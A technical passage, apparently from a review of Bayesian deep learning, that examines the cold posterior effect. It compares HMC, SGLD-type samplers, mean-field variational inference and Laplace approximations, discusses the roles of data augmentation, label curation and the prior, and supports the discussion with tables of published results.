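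Several earlier papers on Bayesian networks had already used temperatures far below 1, in two cases because of unintended tempering in the code. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published work in which a Bayesian deep network performed well at T = 1.

### Was the sampler at fault?

A poor result at T = 1 could mean that the posterior predicts badly or that the sampler did not reach it. Wenzel and colleagues used the momentum of each block of weights as one of several checks on the sampler. In an accurate simulation, this momentum follows a known Gaussian distribution, so its average squared size should fall inside a 99% interval 99% of the time. They improved the simulation by rescaling the steps layer by layer and by repeatedly shrinking the step size before saving each network. The table shows the results at T = 1 with both improvements and with neither.

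| Network | Improvements | Blocks inside the 99% interval | Accuracy | Test log predictive density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Both | 98.9% | 88.2% | −0.358 |
| ResNet-20 | Neither | 67.6% | 86.9% | −0.507 |
| CNN-LSTM | Both | 95.4% | 82.0% | −0.425 |
| CNN-LSTM | Neither | 38.4% | 50.0% | −0.698 |

A second check takes the inner product of the weights and the gradient of U, divided by the number of weights. Its mean should equal T, and it came to 0.94 for the ResNet and 0.99 for the CNN-LSTM. This check is weak, because it gave 1.01 for the CNN-LSTM run that did no better than guessing. Both checks test only whether the sampler moves correctly from where it is, so they cannot detect a large region of the posterior that it never reached.

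A shortage of samples could not explain the result either. The researchers fitted a curve to the scores of ensembles of different sizes and estimated that infinitely many ResNet samples would score −0.341 at T = 1, still worse than the cold posteriors. The best temperature also stayed below 1 when they varied the batch size between 32 and 256.

The most informative check used synthetic data, so that the model and prior were correct by construction. They drew a small network from its prior, used it to label 100 random inputs with five features each, and then sampled the posteriors of networks with one to three layers of ten units. Both their sampler and HMC predicted best at T = 1, as expected from Aitchison's 1975 theorem, and gave almost the same predictions. The sampler therefore works on tiny networks, so the results on the real tasks mean either that it fails on larger networks or that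 something about the data, the likelihood or the prior is wrong.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same networks

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested the first explanation by running HMC on nearly the same networks. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the surface U(w). It gives the particle a random push, follows its path in many small steps and proposes the end point as the next sample. An accept-reject test then corrects the error from the finite step size. Each step uses the gradient over the whole training set, so it takes one epoch.

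On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 steps and about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. The researchers ran three independent chains and kept 720 samples after discarding the initial ones. The whole run took as much computation as over 60 million epochs of training, compared with 500 epochs for one SGD network and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50. The researchers used 40,960 training images without augmentation and replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one training example depend on the others in its batch.

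At T = 1, the HMC average was 89.6% accurate, the ensemble 88.5% and the single SGD network 83.4%. HMC also had the highest log predictive density on CIFAR-10, on the harder CIFAR-100 and on the film reviews. A shorter run of 80 samples on the reviews reached 86.6% accuracy and a log predictive density of −0.311. On five small regression data sets, HMC's log score was at least as good as that of every method it was compared with.

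The gain in calibration was smaller. The single SGD network was badly overconfident and had the highest ECE, but HMC was calibrated about as well as the other averaging methods. On CIFAR-10, HMC was slightly underconfident and the deep ensemble was better calibrated. HMC's advantage over the ensemble in log score therefore seems to come from something other than calibration.

Izmailov and colleagues also varied the temperature from 0.03 to 10 on the film reviews. Accuracy and log predictive density were best at T = 1, while the ECE was slightly better at lower temperatures. The T = 1 average beat both SGD and a deep ensemble on all three measures. The ensemble had 50 members according to the text and the list of settings, but 10 according to a figure caption. When they ran the original sampler's published code on this task, they got an accuracy of 85.5% and a log score of −0.35 at T = 1,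 well above the original 82% and −0.425. The poor result on film reviews may therefore have come more from the original run than from the posterior.

HMC is exact only in the limit of long runs. One convergence check compares the spread of the pooled chains with the spread within each chain, and a ratio near 1 suggests that the chains agree. The ratio was below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and for 98% on the film reviews. Some individual weights had very large ratios, so the chains were sampling different regions of weight space. On CIFAR-10, one chain predicted the same class as the other two combined for 94% of the test images. The HMC predictions approximate the posterior predictive well, though not exactly, and are probably the best approximations anyone has made for networks of this kind.

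### Weak samples and a strong average

The average over HMC samples predicts better than an SGD solution, but Izmailov and colleagues found that single samples predict worse, because HMC samples weights with a higher training loss than SGD reaches. The earlier calculation for regular models predicts this.

Averaging makes up for this because the samples fail on different images. The researchers plotted the probability that each of 100 successive samples gave to the true label of several test images. It was always near 1 for some images but swung between nearly 1 and nearly 0 for others, so single samples were often confidently wrong while the average was not. Averaging helps here in the same way as mixing networks A, B and C did in the first section.

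This may also explain why the results hardly depended on the width of the prior. A wide prior on the weights favours large logits and therefore confident networks. A flexible network can fit the training labels while staying confident. But a mixture of overconfident networks can still be well calibrated if their mistakes differ. In HMC runs with a wide range of prior variances, the posterior average always beat SGD, although very small variances made its predictions worse.

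### Data augmentation

The main reason the ResNet posterior did badly in the first study turned out to be data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each image. Wenzel and colleagues used it, but Izmailov and colleagues did not. To isolate its effect, the second group ran the first group's sampler on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation, and with both kinds of normalisation.

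| Normalisation | Augmentation | Log predictive density, T = 1 | Log predictive density, T = 0.1 | Accuracy, T = 1 | Accuracy, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | −0.376 | −0.282 | 87.5% | 91.1% |
| Filter response | Yes | −0.434 | −0.317 | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Batch | No | −0.401 | −0.479 | 86.9% | 85.2% |
| Filter response | No | −0.471 | −0.574 | 84.3% | 80.8% |

Cooling raised the log score by about 0.1 nats with augmentation and lowered it by about as much without, regardless of the type of normalisation. An appendix to the first study already contained a similar result. Without augmentation or batch normalisation, the log score was −0.392 at T = 1 and −0.393 at T = 0.02, although accuracy was slightly higher at the lower temperature (87.8% against 87.1%).

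One explanation is that augmentation makes the posterior undercount the data. Training with augmentation replaces each image's log-likelihood with its average over random transformations h:

E_h[log p(yᵢ | h(xᵢ), w)]

Each image counts as one observation, however many augmented versions of it the network sees. If those versions carried as much information as K separate images, the log-likelihood should be K times larger, and raising the likelihood to the power 1/T with T = 1/K would make it so. Augmented versions of the same image overlap heavily, so the right K is unknown. The table is consistent with this explanation, since augmentation improved the log score by only 0.02 to 0.04 nats at T = 1 but by 0.20 to 0.26 nats at T = 0.1.

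Another explanation is that the averaged log-likelihood is not a proper likelihood. A proper version could average the probabilities over the transformations and then take the logarithm. By Jensen's inequality, the averaged log-likelihood is a lower bound on the result. Wenzel and colleagues concluded from this bound that the number of training examples should not be adjusted for augmentation, which contradicts the undercounting argument.

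Nabarro and colleagues tested the second explanation in 2022 by building augmentation into the model in a principled way. The cold posterior effect persisted, as Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) note in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*. This result is consistent with the table because a proper likelihood can still give the augmented images too little weight. Removing augmentation can therefore remove the effect even if correcting the likelihood does not.

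Zhang (2024), in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, offers a more general condition. Let τ = 1/T be the power on the likelihood, and let L(w) be the expected test loss of a single weight setting. As τ rises, the average test loss of the posterior draws changes at the rate

d/dτ E[L(w)] = −Cov(total training loss, L(w))

where the covariance is taken over draws from the posterior. Cooling helps the draws if those that fit the training set better also tend to predict new data better. Useful augmentation should strengthen this link, because a network that recognises an image and its mirror image has learned something that carries over to new images. In an experiment with the handwritten digits of MNIST, standard augmentation made cooling beneficial. A deliberately useless augmentation, which scrambled the pixels of training images in a fixed way, made cooling harmful. These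 results concern the average loss of single draws, and Zhang derives an analogous condition for their mixture.

### Curated labels and overestimated noise

Another group of explanations concerns the labels. The softmax likelihood treats each label as a random draw from the predicted probabilities, but benchmark labels are much less noisy than that because the people who assemble the datasets tend to leave out ambiguous images.

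Laurence Aitchison (not the Aitchison of the 1975 theorem) modelled this in 2021 by assuming that S people label each image independently and that the image enters the data set only if they all agree. If one person chooses label y with probability p(y | x, w), all S choose it with probability p(y | x, w)^S. The likelihood of a retained label is therefore already raised to the power S, so Bayes' rule for the curated data gives a posterior that looks cold, with T = 1/S on the likelihood. For example, if each of three people would choose "cat" with probability 0.8 and "dog" with probability 0.2, they agree on "cat" 51.2% of the time and on "dog" 0.8% of the time. The image is dropped the other 48% of the time, and 98.5% of the retained images are labelled "cat".

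Wenzel and colleagues had considered the same construction and rejected it. The probabilities raised to a power sum to less than one, so the construction assigns the remainder to an extra outcome. They called this non-Bayesian because the model would give probability to an event known to be impossible. In the curation model, the extra outcome can occur because it represents disagreement among the labellers.

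According to Zhang, Aitchison found that adding noise to the labels weakened the cold posterior effect, as the curation theory predicts. The test without augmentation is harder to reconcile with the theory, because cooling lowered the log score even though the images had the same curated labels. That test compared only T = 1 and T = 0.1, so milder cooling, such as T = ⅓, could still have helped. But curation alone does not explain why cooling to T = 0.1 helps with augmentation and hurts without it.

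Adlam and colleagues (2020) and Kapoor and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly that Bayesian networks assume too much label noise, whatever makes the labels clean. Linear regression shows how this produces a cold posterior effect. Suppose the model has a flat prior and fixes the noise variance at 1, while the true value is 0.8. At a test input with leverage 1, the posterior predictive variance is 2, but the mean squared error is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Raising the likelihood to the power 1/T changes the predictive variance to 1 + T, so T = 0.6 matches that error. If the true noise variance were 1.5, the best temperature would be 2, which is a warm posterior.

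Cooling is a crude correction for this error because the prediction still adds the wrong noise variance of 1. At an input with h = 0.25, the actual squared error is 1, and no temperature above zero is low enough to match it. Fitting the noise variance would correct the predictions at every input. In classification, the analogous remedy is a likelihood that assumes less label noise, such as the one Kapoor and colleagues proposed. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), a review, reports that modelling label noise correctly removes only part of the cold posterior effect.

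### The prior

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior might be causing the cold posterior effect. They drew weights for the ResNet from N(0, 1) and found that a typical draw assigned almost every CIFAR-10 image to the same few classes, which is an implausible assumption to make before seeing the labels. However, the effect persisted when they varied the prior variance from 0.001 to 10 and when they scaled the variance to the size of each layer.

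The shape of the prior may matter more. Fortuin and colleagues found that heavy-tailed priors, which allow a few large weights, reduced the effect in fully connected networks. Zhang reports that such priors did not remove it in convolutional networks. In the HMC experiments on film reviews, a prior with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian raised the log score from −0.311 to −0.304, a small gain from a single chain.

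In November 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a broader comparison. They trained networks on three image datasets without data augmentation, using Gaussian, Laplace, Cauchy and Student-t priors, seven approximate inference methods and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The curves for the four priors were nearly the same, but the choice of approximation made a much larger difference. That choice can itself cause a cold posterior effect. They fixed the parameters of each prior in advance, so the results do not rule out a benefit from priors designed for a particular architecture.

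A prior could in principle do exactly what cooling does. Wilson and Izmailov had argued in 2020 that a cold posterior is simply the Bayes posterior for a sharper likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues pointed out an error in this argument. The sharper probabilities p(y | x, w)^τ have to be rescaled to sum to one, and the rescaling constant depends on the weights. Zhang, extending a 2021 result by Zeno and colleagues, moves this constant into the prior. A cold posterior is then the Bayes posterior for the rescaled likelihood and the new prior

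q(w | inputs) ∝ p(w) ∏ᵢ Σ_y p(y | xᵢ, w)^τ

The new prior favours networks that make confident predictions on the training inputs, whatever the labels are. With two classes and τ = 2, a network that gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.50 for an input, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 contributes 0.98. Each such input therefore nearly doubles the relative weight of the confident network. Marek and colleagues (2024) used a prior that favours confident predictions and reported that, at T = 1, it performed nearly as well as a cold posterior.

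Zhang's conclusion that cooling is a fully Bayesian method goes a little too far. A Bayesian who adopted the sharper likelihood would also use it to predict, but in the experiments, researchers sample from the cold posterior and predict with the original softmax. The equivalence therefore shows which assumptions would justify the weight each network gets in the average, but not the predictions themselves.

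### Underfitting

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem meant to cover all these causes. They say that a posterior underfits if some other distribution over the weights has both a lower average training loss and a lower test loss. As τ rises, the total training loss of the posterior draws changes at the rate

d/dτ E[−log p(D | w)] = −Var[log p(D | w)]

A variance is never negative, so cooling always improves the average fit to the training data. If cooling also improves the test loss (the cold posterior effect), the original posterior underfits by definition, because the cooler one does better on both training and test data.

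The proof is correct, but cooling always lowers the training loss, so the only substantial condition is that it also lowers the test loss, which is the cold posterior effect itself. The theorem is still useful because it shows that not every misspecification leads to a cold posterior. For example, a model that assumes too little noise overfits and does better with a warm posterior. However, the theorem does not identify what makes a particular posterior underfit.

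A second result in the same work is more informative. It compares the current posterior with the average of the posteriors obtained by updating on one new example drawn from the true process. At τ = 1, slight cooling improves the test loss exactly when this average fits the training data better than the current posterior does. If new examples followed the posterior predictive, the average would equal the current posterior, and T = 1 would be optimal to first order. A cold posterior effect therefore means that real examples differ from the posterior predictive in such a way that updating on them also improves the fit to the training data, on average.

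The experiments show that such a mismatch arises easily. In linear regressions with more coefficients than observations, where the posterior can be calculated exactly, Zhang produced a cold posterior effect by setting the noise too high or by choosing a poor prior. The effect was much weaker with 50 data points than with 5. On MNIST, a small convolutional network with an extremely narrow prior underfitted badly, and cooling the posterior improved it a great deal. The gain was much smaller with a standard prior, and using a larger network also reduced it.

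Wenzel and colleagues had found the opposite relationship with size. The best temperature fell as they added layers or units to fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Zhang attributes the difference to the kind of tempering, because the earlier study cooled the prior as well as the likelihood, which does not necessarily improve the training fit. The theorem does not cover this kind of tempering, so it does not directly apply to the experiments that started the dispute.

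### How far the evidence reaches

The HMC results refute the general claim that a Bayes posterior at T = 1 predicts worse than a single trained network, but they do not show that an exact posterior beats the best ordinary training. Izmailov and colleagues used no data augmentation for any method, which greatly reduced SGD's accuracy. Their single SGD network reached 83.4% on CIFAR-10, while the augmented SGD network in the first study reached 92.2%, above the 89.6% of the HMC average. The networks and the number of training images differed somewhat between the studies, so the comparison is rough. Still, these experiments give no evidence that a T = 1 posterior would improve on SGD when the data can be augmented.

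Izmailov and colleagues left HMC with augmentation to future work. It would require a likelihood that gives augmented images the right weight, and there is no agreed way to construct one. They also did not vary the temperature under HMC on CIFAR-10, so the conclusion that this task needs no cooling is based on runs of the approximate sampler.

The evidence is also limited by network size, since ResNet-20 has roughly 270,000 weights, far fewer than most networks in current use. Even at that size, each HMC sample took an hour on hundreds of chips. If the best temperature falls as networks grow, as it did in the fully connected networks, good performance at T = 1 on a small ResNet is weak evidence about large models. If it falls only because a fixed prior becomes less suitable, a better prior could make T = 1 the best choice again. For practical work, Cheng and colleagues recommend choosing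 the temperature on validation data, which still allows T = 1 when it predicts best.

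## How much of the gain survives approximate inference?

The HMC run on ResNet-20 used as much computation as 60 million epochs of training, which is too much for ordinary use. Practical methods sample from a distribution that approximates the posterior and requires less computation, but Aitchison's theorem does not apply to the resulting averages.

The best way to isolate the effect of averaging is to compare an approximate average with the plug-in at its own centre, since both come from the same training run. Many studies use a separately trained network as the baseline, which can mislead. For example, in Sommer and colleagues' comparison using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a Laplace average was 89.2% accurate and an ordinary network 85.4%. But a Laplace approximation only adds noise to the weights of a finished network, so most of that difference probably comes from the training settings. The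 Laplace average had a slightly lower log predictive density, −0.453 against −0.439.

### How the common methods form their averages

Most approximate inference methods that need little compute produce a Gaussian over the weights, with mean m and covariance S. Averaging combines predictions from weights sampled from this Gaussian, while the plug-in prediction uses only m.

Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own mean and variance and treats the weights as independent, so S is diagonal. It chooses the means and variances to minimise the KL divergence from the Gaussian to the posterior. Bayes by Backprop (2015) does this by gradient descent. At each step it draws random noise ε for every weight, sets w = m + sε, computes the training loss at w, and adjusts the mean m and standard deviation s. IVON (Shen et al., 2024) fits the same kind of Gaussian with updates similar to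 those of the Adam optimiser. It also computes gradients at randomly perturbed weights, and it keeps a running estimate of the loss's curvature for each weight. This estimate sets both the step size and the variance, so the variance is smaller for weights to which the loss is more sensitive. After training, the user can predict with m alone or average predictions over sampled weights.

For the Laplace approximation, m is the MAP estimate and S is the inverse of the curvature matrix. With d weights, this matrix has d² entries, so large networks need a simplified version, such as its diagonal or a factored block for each layer (KFAC). Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues (2026) write in *Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* that the usual next step is to sample weights and average the predictions, which makes prediction take much more computation.

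Monte Carlo dropout needs no explicit Gaussian. Dropout training switches off each unit with probability p at every step. An ordinary dropout network then predicts with all its units on, suitably rescaled, and this is the plug-in. Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to keep the random switching on at test time and average the probabilities over many passes, which they interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. Suppose a logit is the sum of contributions cᵢ from the last hidden units. The switching gives it a variance of

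p/(1 − p) · Σᵢcᵢ²

With dropout at p = 0.5 and nine units that contribute ⅓ each, the logit has mean 3 and variance 1, and averaging lowers the probability from 0.95 to about 0.93. The variance formula doesn't include the number of training examples, so doubling the data need not reduce the variance unless someone retunes p. In a regular model, doubling the data halves the posterior variance.

SWAG, from Maddox and colleagues in 2019, fits a Gaussian to the path of SGD late in training. It keeps running means of the weights and their squares, and the last few deviations from the mean. The averaged weights become m, so the plug-in at the centre is the stochastic weight averaging solution described earlier. S combines the variance of each weight with the correlations in the saved deviations. The Gaussian's width depends on the learning rate and batch size, so it matches the posterior's only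 if these happen to be suitable.

### Sampling the network or its linear approximation

Laplace predictions can be poor even when the MAP estimate is excellent. One example is a tiny network f(x) = w₁w₂x with N(0, 1) priors on both weights and plentiful data establishing that w₁w₂ is 1. One MAP estimate is close to w₁ = w₂ = 1. Raising one weight and lowering the other by the same small amount leaves the product unchanged to first order. The standard curvature estimate, generalised Gauss–Newton, uses only first derivatives of the network, so the data contribute no curvature in this direction and the Gaussian keeps the prior's variance of 1 there.

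But the product does change at larger distances. After a move of length t in this direction it is

(1 + t/√2)(1 − t/√2) = 1 − t²/2

The product averages 0.5 when t is drawn from N(0, 1), so the sampled networks predict 0.5x on average instead of x. The exact posterior does not have this error because it follows the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where every network predicts x. The Gaussian extends along a straight line that leaves the curve, and a real network has many such directions.

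Immer, Korzepa and Bauer proposed the remedy in 2021. Because the Gauss–Newton matrix treats the network as linear in its weights, they argued that one should also predict with the linear version,

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, m) + J(x)(w − m)

where J(x) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. In the example, this model predicts x for every t. In general its logits are Gaussian, with the plug-in's logits as their mean and J(x)SJ(x)′ as their covariance. For two classes, the average is approximately MacKay's moderated output, so linearising protects the accuracy of the central network.

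The strongest evidence that Laplace averages can do worse than their own centre comes from networks sampled without linearisation. Pitas and Arbel (2023), in *The Fine Print on Tempered Posteriors*, trained ten MAP estimates for each of four image data sets, using a wide residual network for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and a smaller convolutional network for Fashion-MNIST. Around each estimate they fitted a KFAC Laplace approximation, chose the prior variance by marginal likelihood, and averaged the predictions of 100 sampled networks. They then varied the power on the likelihood. As it grows, S shrinks to zero and the average becomes the plug-in prediction, so one curve shows how much averaging contributes.

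The coldest posterior almost always had the best test accuracy, so averaging gave no improvement over the trained network. Log loss was best with a cold posterior on some data sets, a warm one on others and T = 1 on the rest. Averaging could lower the calibration error, but this reduced accuracy except on Fashion-MNIST. Data augmentation on the two CIFAR sets did not change the pattern.

Pitas and Arbel consider these results consistent with earlier sampling experiments, and they conclude that a deterministic network is nearly always best for accuracy. But the bending in the product example probably contributes to the loss of accuracy, and it affects Gaussian approximations more than samplers that can follow the curve. The loss is therefore better evidence against this way of using a Laplace approximation than against averaging in general.

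### Why independent weights inflate the predictions

In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove that mean-field inference for linear regression makes underconfident predictions on inputs like the training data. The method has a reputation for overconfidence because it understates the variance of the weights.

Their example is the model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise, with training inputs for which x₁ = x₂, so the data carry information only about the sum w₁ + w₂. Suppose there are ten inputs, each (1, 1) or (−1, −1), with noise variance 1 and N(0, 1) priors. The weights then have a strong negative correlation in the exact posterior. If one is too high, the other is usually too low, and the errors nearly cancel in the sum.

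The inverse of the posterior covariance has 11 on its diagonal and 10 elsewhere. The best independent Gaussian keeps the exact posterior mean and gives each weight a variance of 1/11, the reciprocal of the diagonal entry.

| Variance of | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight | 0.524 | 0.091 |
| The prediction at (1, 1) | 0.095 | 0.182 |
| The prediction at (1, −1) | 2.000 | 0.182 |

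Mean-field inference makes each weight's variance almost six times too small. But at the input (1, 1), it makes the variance of the prediction 1.91 times the exact value, because it treats the weights' errors as independent and misses that they cancel. At (1, −1), an input unlike any in the training set, the predictive variance is only 0.09 times the exact value. These two ratios average to 1. Odgers and colleagues prove that the ratio always averages to 1 over the eigenvectors of the exact posterior covariance, so if mean-field inference understates the variance in some of these directions, it must overstate it in others.

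The general theorem has a short proof. Let V be the total variance of all d weights, λ² the prior variance of each and σ² the noise variance. Averaged over the n training inputs, the variance of the prediction is

(σ²/n)(d − V/λ²)

for the exact posterior and for the mean-field approximation alike. The mean-field V is never the larger of the two, so its average predictive variance is never the smaller. In the example, V is 1.048 for the exact posterior and 0.182 for the approximation, and the formula returns the 0.095 and 0.182 of the table.

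The problem grows with the number of weights. Suppose the ten training inputs keep the same length but lie along the diagonal of d-dimensional space. At a test input like them, the exact variance is still 0.095, while the mean-field variance is 2/(1 + 20/d). The table gives the expected loss relative to the exact posterior predictive, in nats per test point.

| Weights (d) | Mean-field variance | Loss of mean-field average | Loss of plug-in at its centre | Best temperature |
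|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.0014 | 0.0021 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.039 | 0.0021 | 0.14 |
| 1,024 | 1.96 | 0.18 | 0.0021 | 0.05 |

With two weights, the mean-field average retains about a third of the small benefit of exact averaging. With ten, it does much worse than the plug-in. With 1,024, its variance is almost back to the prior's value of 2. Odgers and colleagues likewise found in their own simulations with 1,024 dimensions that the mean-field average scored far worse than the MAP plug-in.

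Cooling corrects this in the linear model, where a posterior temperature of T multiplies the mean-field covariance by T and leaves the mean unchanged. The temperatures in the last column therefore make the predictions at such inputs exact. So a cold posterior effect can appear even with a correct likelihood, a correct prior and no data augmentation. This is consistent with Aitchison's theorem, because T = 1 remains optimal for the exact posterior. A cold posterior effect under mean-field inference is thus weak evidence that anything is wrong with the Bayesian model itself.

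The theorem averages only over the training inputs. When there are fewer examples than weights, a new input from the same source can have a large component that the training inputs lack, and mean-field inference may be overconfident on such inputs. Odgers and colleagues tested this in regressions on standard data sets, with 500 fixed nonlinear features. Over 15 random splits, the temperature that best matched the exact predictions was below 1 on held-out data from the same distribution, by every measure of distance they tried.

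The evidence for neural networks is more limited. In one experiment, two networks were trained with IVON on a one-dimensional sine curve, one with layers of 16 units and the other with layers of 512. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the wide network had much broader uncertainty bands where it had seen data. The linear theory predicts this, although there was no exact posterior to compare with. Coker and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for certain wide mean-field networks, the predictions revert to the prior as the width increases.

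In the ResNet-18 comparison by Sommer and colleagues, IVON with the default settings of its published code was 87.4% accurate, two percentage points above the ordinary network, but its log predictive density was −1.62. Uniform guessing among ten classes scores −2.30. Either inflated variance, which flattens the probabilities, or a few extremely confident errors could explain IVON's low score, and Sommer and colleagues did not report calibration for this run. Poor tuning may also have contributed, since Shen and colleagues report that IVON matches or outperforms Adam on large networks, with better uncertainty estimates.

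### The cold posterior effect depends on the method

If the approximation causes part of the cold posterior effect, the size of the effect should vary between methods applied to the same model. In the study of priors described earlier, Cheng and colleagues compared seven methods: Bayes by Backprop, IVON, a linearised Laplace approximation with diagonal curvature, and four particle methods. They used convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The baseline was a single network trained by SGD with weight decay.

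A particle method trains several networks at once. Each follows the gradient of the log posterior, while an extra force pushes it away from the others. In Wasserstein gradient descent, this force drives each network away from regions where the others are dense. Stein variational gradient descent also averages the gradients of nearby networks, which can work poorly when there are many weights. Both methods have versions that measure the distance between networks by their weights and versions that measure it by their outputs.

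The two mean-field methods showed a strong cold posterior effect and were the weakest overall, even at their best temperatures. Laplace had good log loss but considerably worse calibration error than the other methods. The particle methods often matched or beat SGD. Those whose particles repel each other in weight space hardly responded to temperature, while those whose particles repel each other in output space responded slightly.

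Cooling affects each family differently, which helps explain the pattern. As T approaches zero, a mean-field or Laplace average collapses to the plug-in at its centre. In a particle method, the gradient of the log posterior dominates the repulsion, so the networks train almost independently and end up as a deep ensemble, which still averages over several solutions. A nearly flat curve from T = 1 to T = 10⁻⁷ suggests that the repulsion between weights contributed little and that these methods worked about as well as a deep ensemble throughout that range. Cheng and colleagues suggest a related reason for the weak response: networks with distant weights can still compute similar functions.

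Their tuning limits what can be concluded from the results about log predictive density. For every method, prior and temperature, they chose the learning rate and batch size with the best validation accuracy, and they attribute a spike in the Laplace log loss to this choice. The search was also small, with three random seeds per setting. However, the poor performance of mean-field inference agrees with the linear theory and appeared on all three data sets.

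### Minibatch samplers

Samplers avoid the Gaussian shape altogether, but they introduce an error of their own. The oldest minibatch method for neural networks, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), repeats the step

w ← w − (ε/2)·g + √ε·ξ

where g estimates the gradient of the negative log posterior from a small batch and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The added noise has variance ε. The batch also makes g noisy, and this contributes a variance proportional to ε². With tiny steps the second term is negligible and the chain samples the posterior, but it moves very slowly. With larger steps the batch noise acts as extra heat and distorts the distribution.

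Later versions are designed to move faster at the same accuracy. Stochastic gradient HMC adds momentum. Cyclical SGLD takes large steps to reach a new region, shrinks them to collect samples there, and repeats. Sommer and colleagues' sampler, pSMILE, moves at constant speed and adds no noise because the batch noise already supplies the randomness. They prove that, in the limit of small steps, this sampling leaves the posterior unchanged if the batch noise is equally strong in all directions, but generally not otherwise. pSMILE therefore rescales each weight by an estimate of its gradient noise, which removes only part of the bias.

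One study measured how much minibatches worsen the results on three regression tasks, using networks of about 700 weights, small enough that full-data sampling is feasible. Each method ran ten chains from trained starting points. The table gives log predictive density. The pSMILE rows use a fixed step size.

| Sampler | Airfoil noise | Bike rentals | Building energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-data sampler | 0.67 | 0.23 | 2.20 |
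| pSMILE, same passes over the data | 0.63 | 0.22 | 2.02 |
| pSMILE, same number of steps | 0.44 | 0.19 | 1.67 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, same passes | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.06 |
| Stochastic gradient HMC, same number of steps | −0.18 | −0.09 | 0.06 |

The methods in all five rows target the same posterior, yet their scores on the energy data differ by up to 2.1 nats. A poor score from one minibatch sampler is therefore weak evidence about how well the exact posterior would predict. pSMILE nearly matches the full-data sampler when both make the same number of passes over the data, but it then needs several times as many steps.

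*Position*, by two of pSMILE's developers, uses results on larger networks to argue that sampling has become practical. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it lists log predictive densities of −0.26 for sampling and −0.30 for a deep ensemble. For a vision transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class set of photographs, it lists −0.77 for sampling and −0.99 for the ensemble. The original tables by Sommer and colleagues agree with these values and also include two older samplers.

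| Method | ResNet-18, log density | Accuracy | Transformer, log density | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | −0.986 | 76.9% |
| Stochastic gradient HMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | −0.784 | 75.8% |
| Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% | −0.782 | 76.4% |
| pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.4% | −0.771 | 77.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard deviations are 0.006 for the ensemble and 0.002 for pSMILE, so the gain of 0.043 nats is too large to be noise in this setup. Cyclical SGLD, a method from 2020, did equally well. On the transformer, all three samplers gained about 0.2 nats, but accuracy barely changed and two of them were slightly less accurate than the ensemble, so most of the gain must come from changes in how confident the predictions are.

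The comparison favours the samplers in some ways. Both methods used eight starting points on CIFAR-10, but the ensemble averaged eight networks, while a pSMILE chain saved 100 networks from each starting point. Sampling also roughly doubled the training time. The transformer result depends heavily on the step size. The published figure is the best of four settings. The other three gave −0.893, −0.938 and −1.059, and the last is worse than the ensemble's result.

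The sampler also relies on a safety rule that rejects any step whose numerical error is unusually large. Without this rule, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 10%, the level of guessing. In single runs of a simpler version, raising the rejection threshold from the 95th to the 99th percentile of the errors lowered the log density from −0.261 to −0.304, which removed the advantage over the ensemble. With such corrections, nobody knows how close the samples come to the posterior, so the scores do not test Bayes' rule as the HMC experiments did.

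The gains were smaller on easier data. With a network of 62,000 weights on Fashion-MNIST, pSMILE with a fixed step size beat the deep ensemble by 0.010 nats, and stochastic gradient HMC beat it by 0.003. *Position* also cites Paulin and colleagues' result for a convolutional network with 73 million weights on CIFAR-10, where sampling had a log loss of 0.31 and stochastic weight averaging had 0.56. That baseline looks weak, since the ordinary ResNet-18, a much smaller network, reached 0.44.

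### One basin or several

A basin is a region of low training loss around one solution. Gaussian methods average within a basin, a deep ensemble averages across several basins using one network from each, and an ensemble of sampling chains does both. The ResNet-18 results can be used to separate the effects of averaging within and across basins. Each entry is a log predictive density on CIFAR-10.

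| | One starting point | Eight starting points |
|---|---|---|
| Trained networks only | −0.439 | −0.303 |
| pSMILE samples from each start | −0.355 | −0.260 |

For this network, training from eight starting points without sampling gains 0.137 nats over the single network, more than the 0.085 nats gained by sampling from one starting point. Doing both gains 0.180 nats, which is less than the sum of the two, so the gains partly overlap.

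The gain from one chain is also hard to attribute to averaging alone, because the chain keeps following the gradient after ordinary training has ended. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 88.6%. A single network at the centre of the chain, such as one with the chain's averaged weights, might have captured some of that improvement, but Sommer and colleagues did not test one.

Zhumekenov, Jasra and colleagues (2026) did include such a baseline in *Score-Based Martingale Posteriors for Deep Neural Networks*, though on a very small scale. They trained a network with 20 weights to tell the inside of a circle from the outside, using 500 noisy examples. They ran one chain of the No-U-Turn sampler, a self-tuning form of HMC, and deliberately kept it to a single basin. They used the mean of the 1,000 sampled weight settings as the plug-in. On 5,000 test points, this single network had a log predictive density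 of −0.1658, compared with −0.1672 for the average over all the samples. Both had an accuracy of 93.0%, and the plug-in's ECE was slightly lower, at 0.016 against 0.021.

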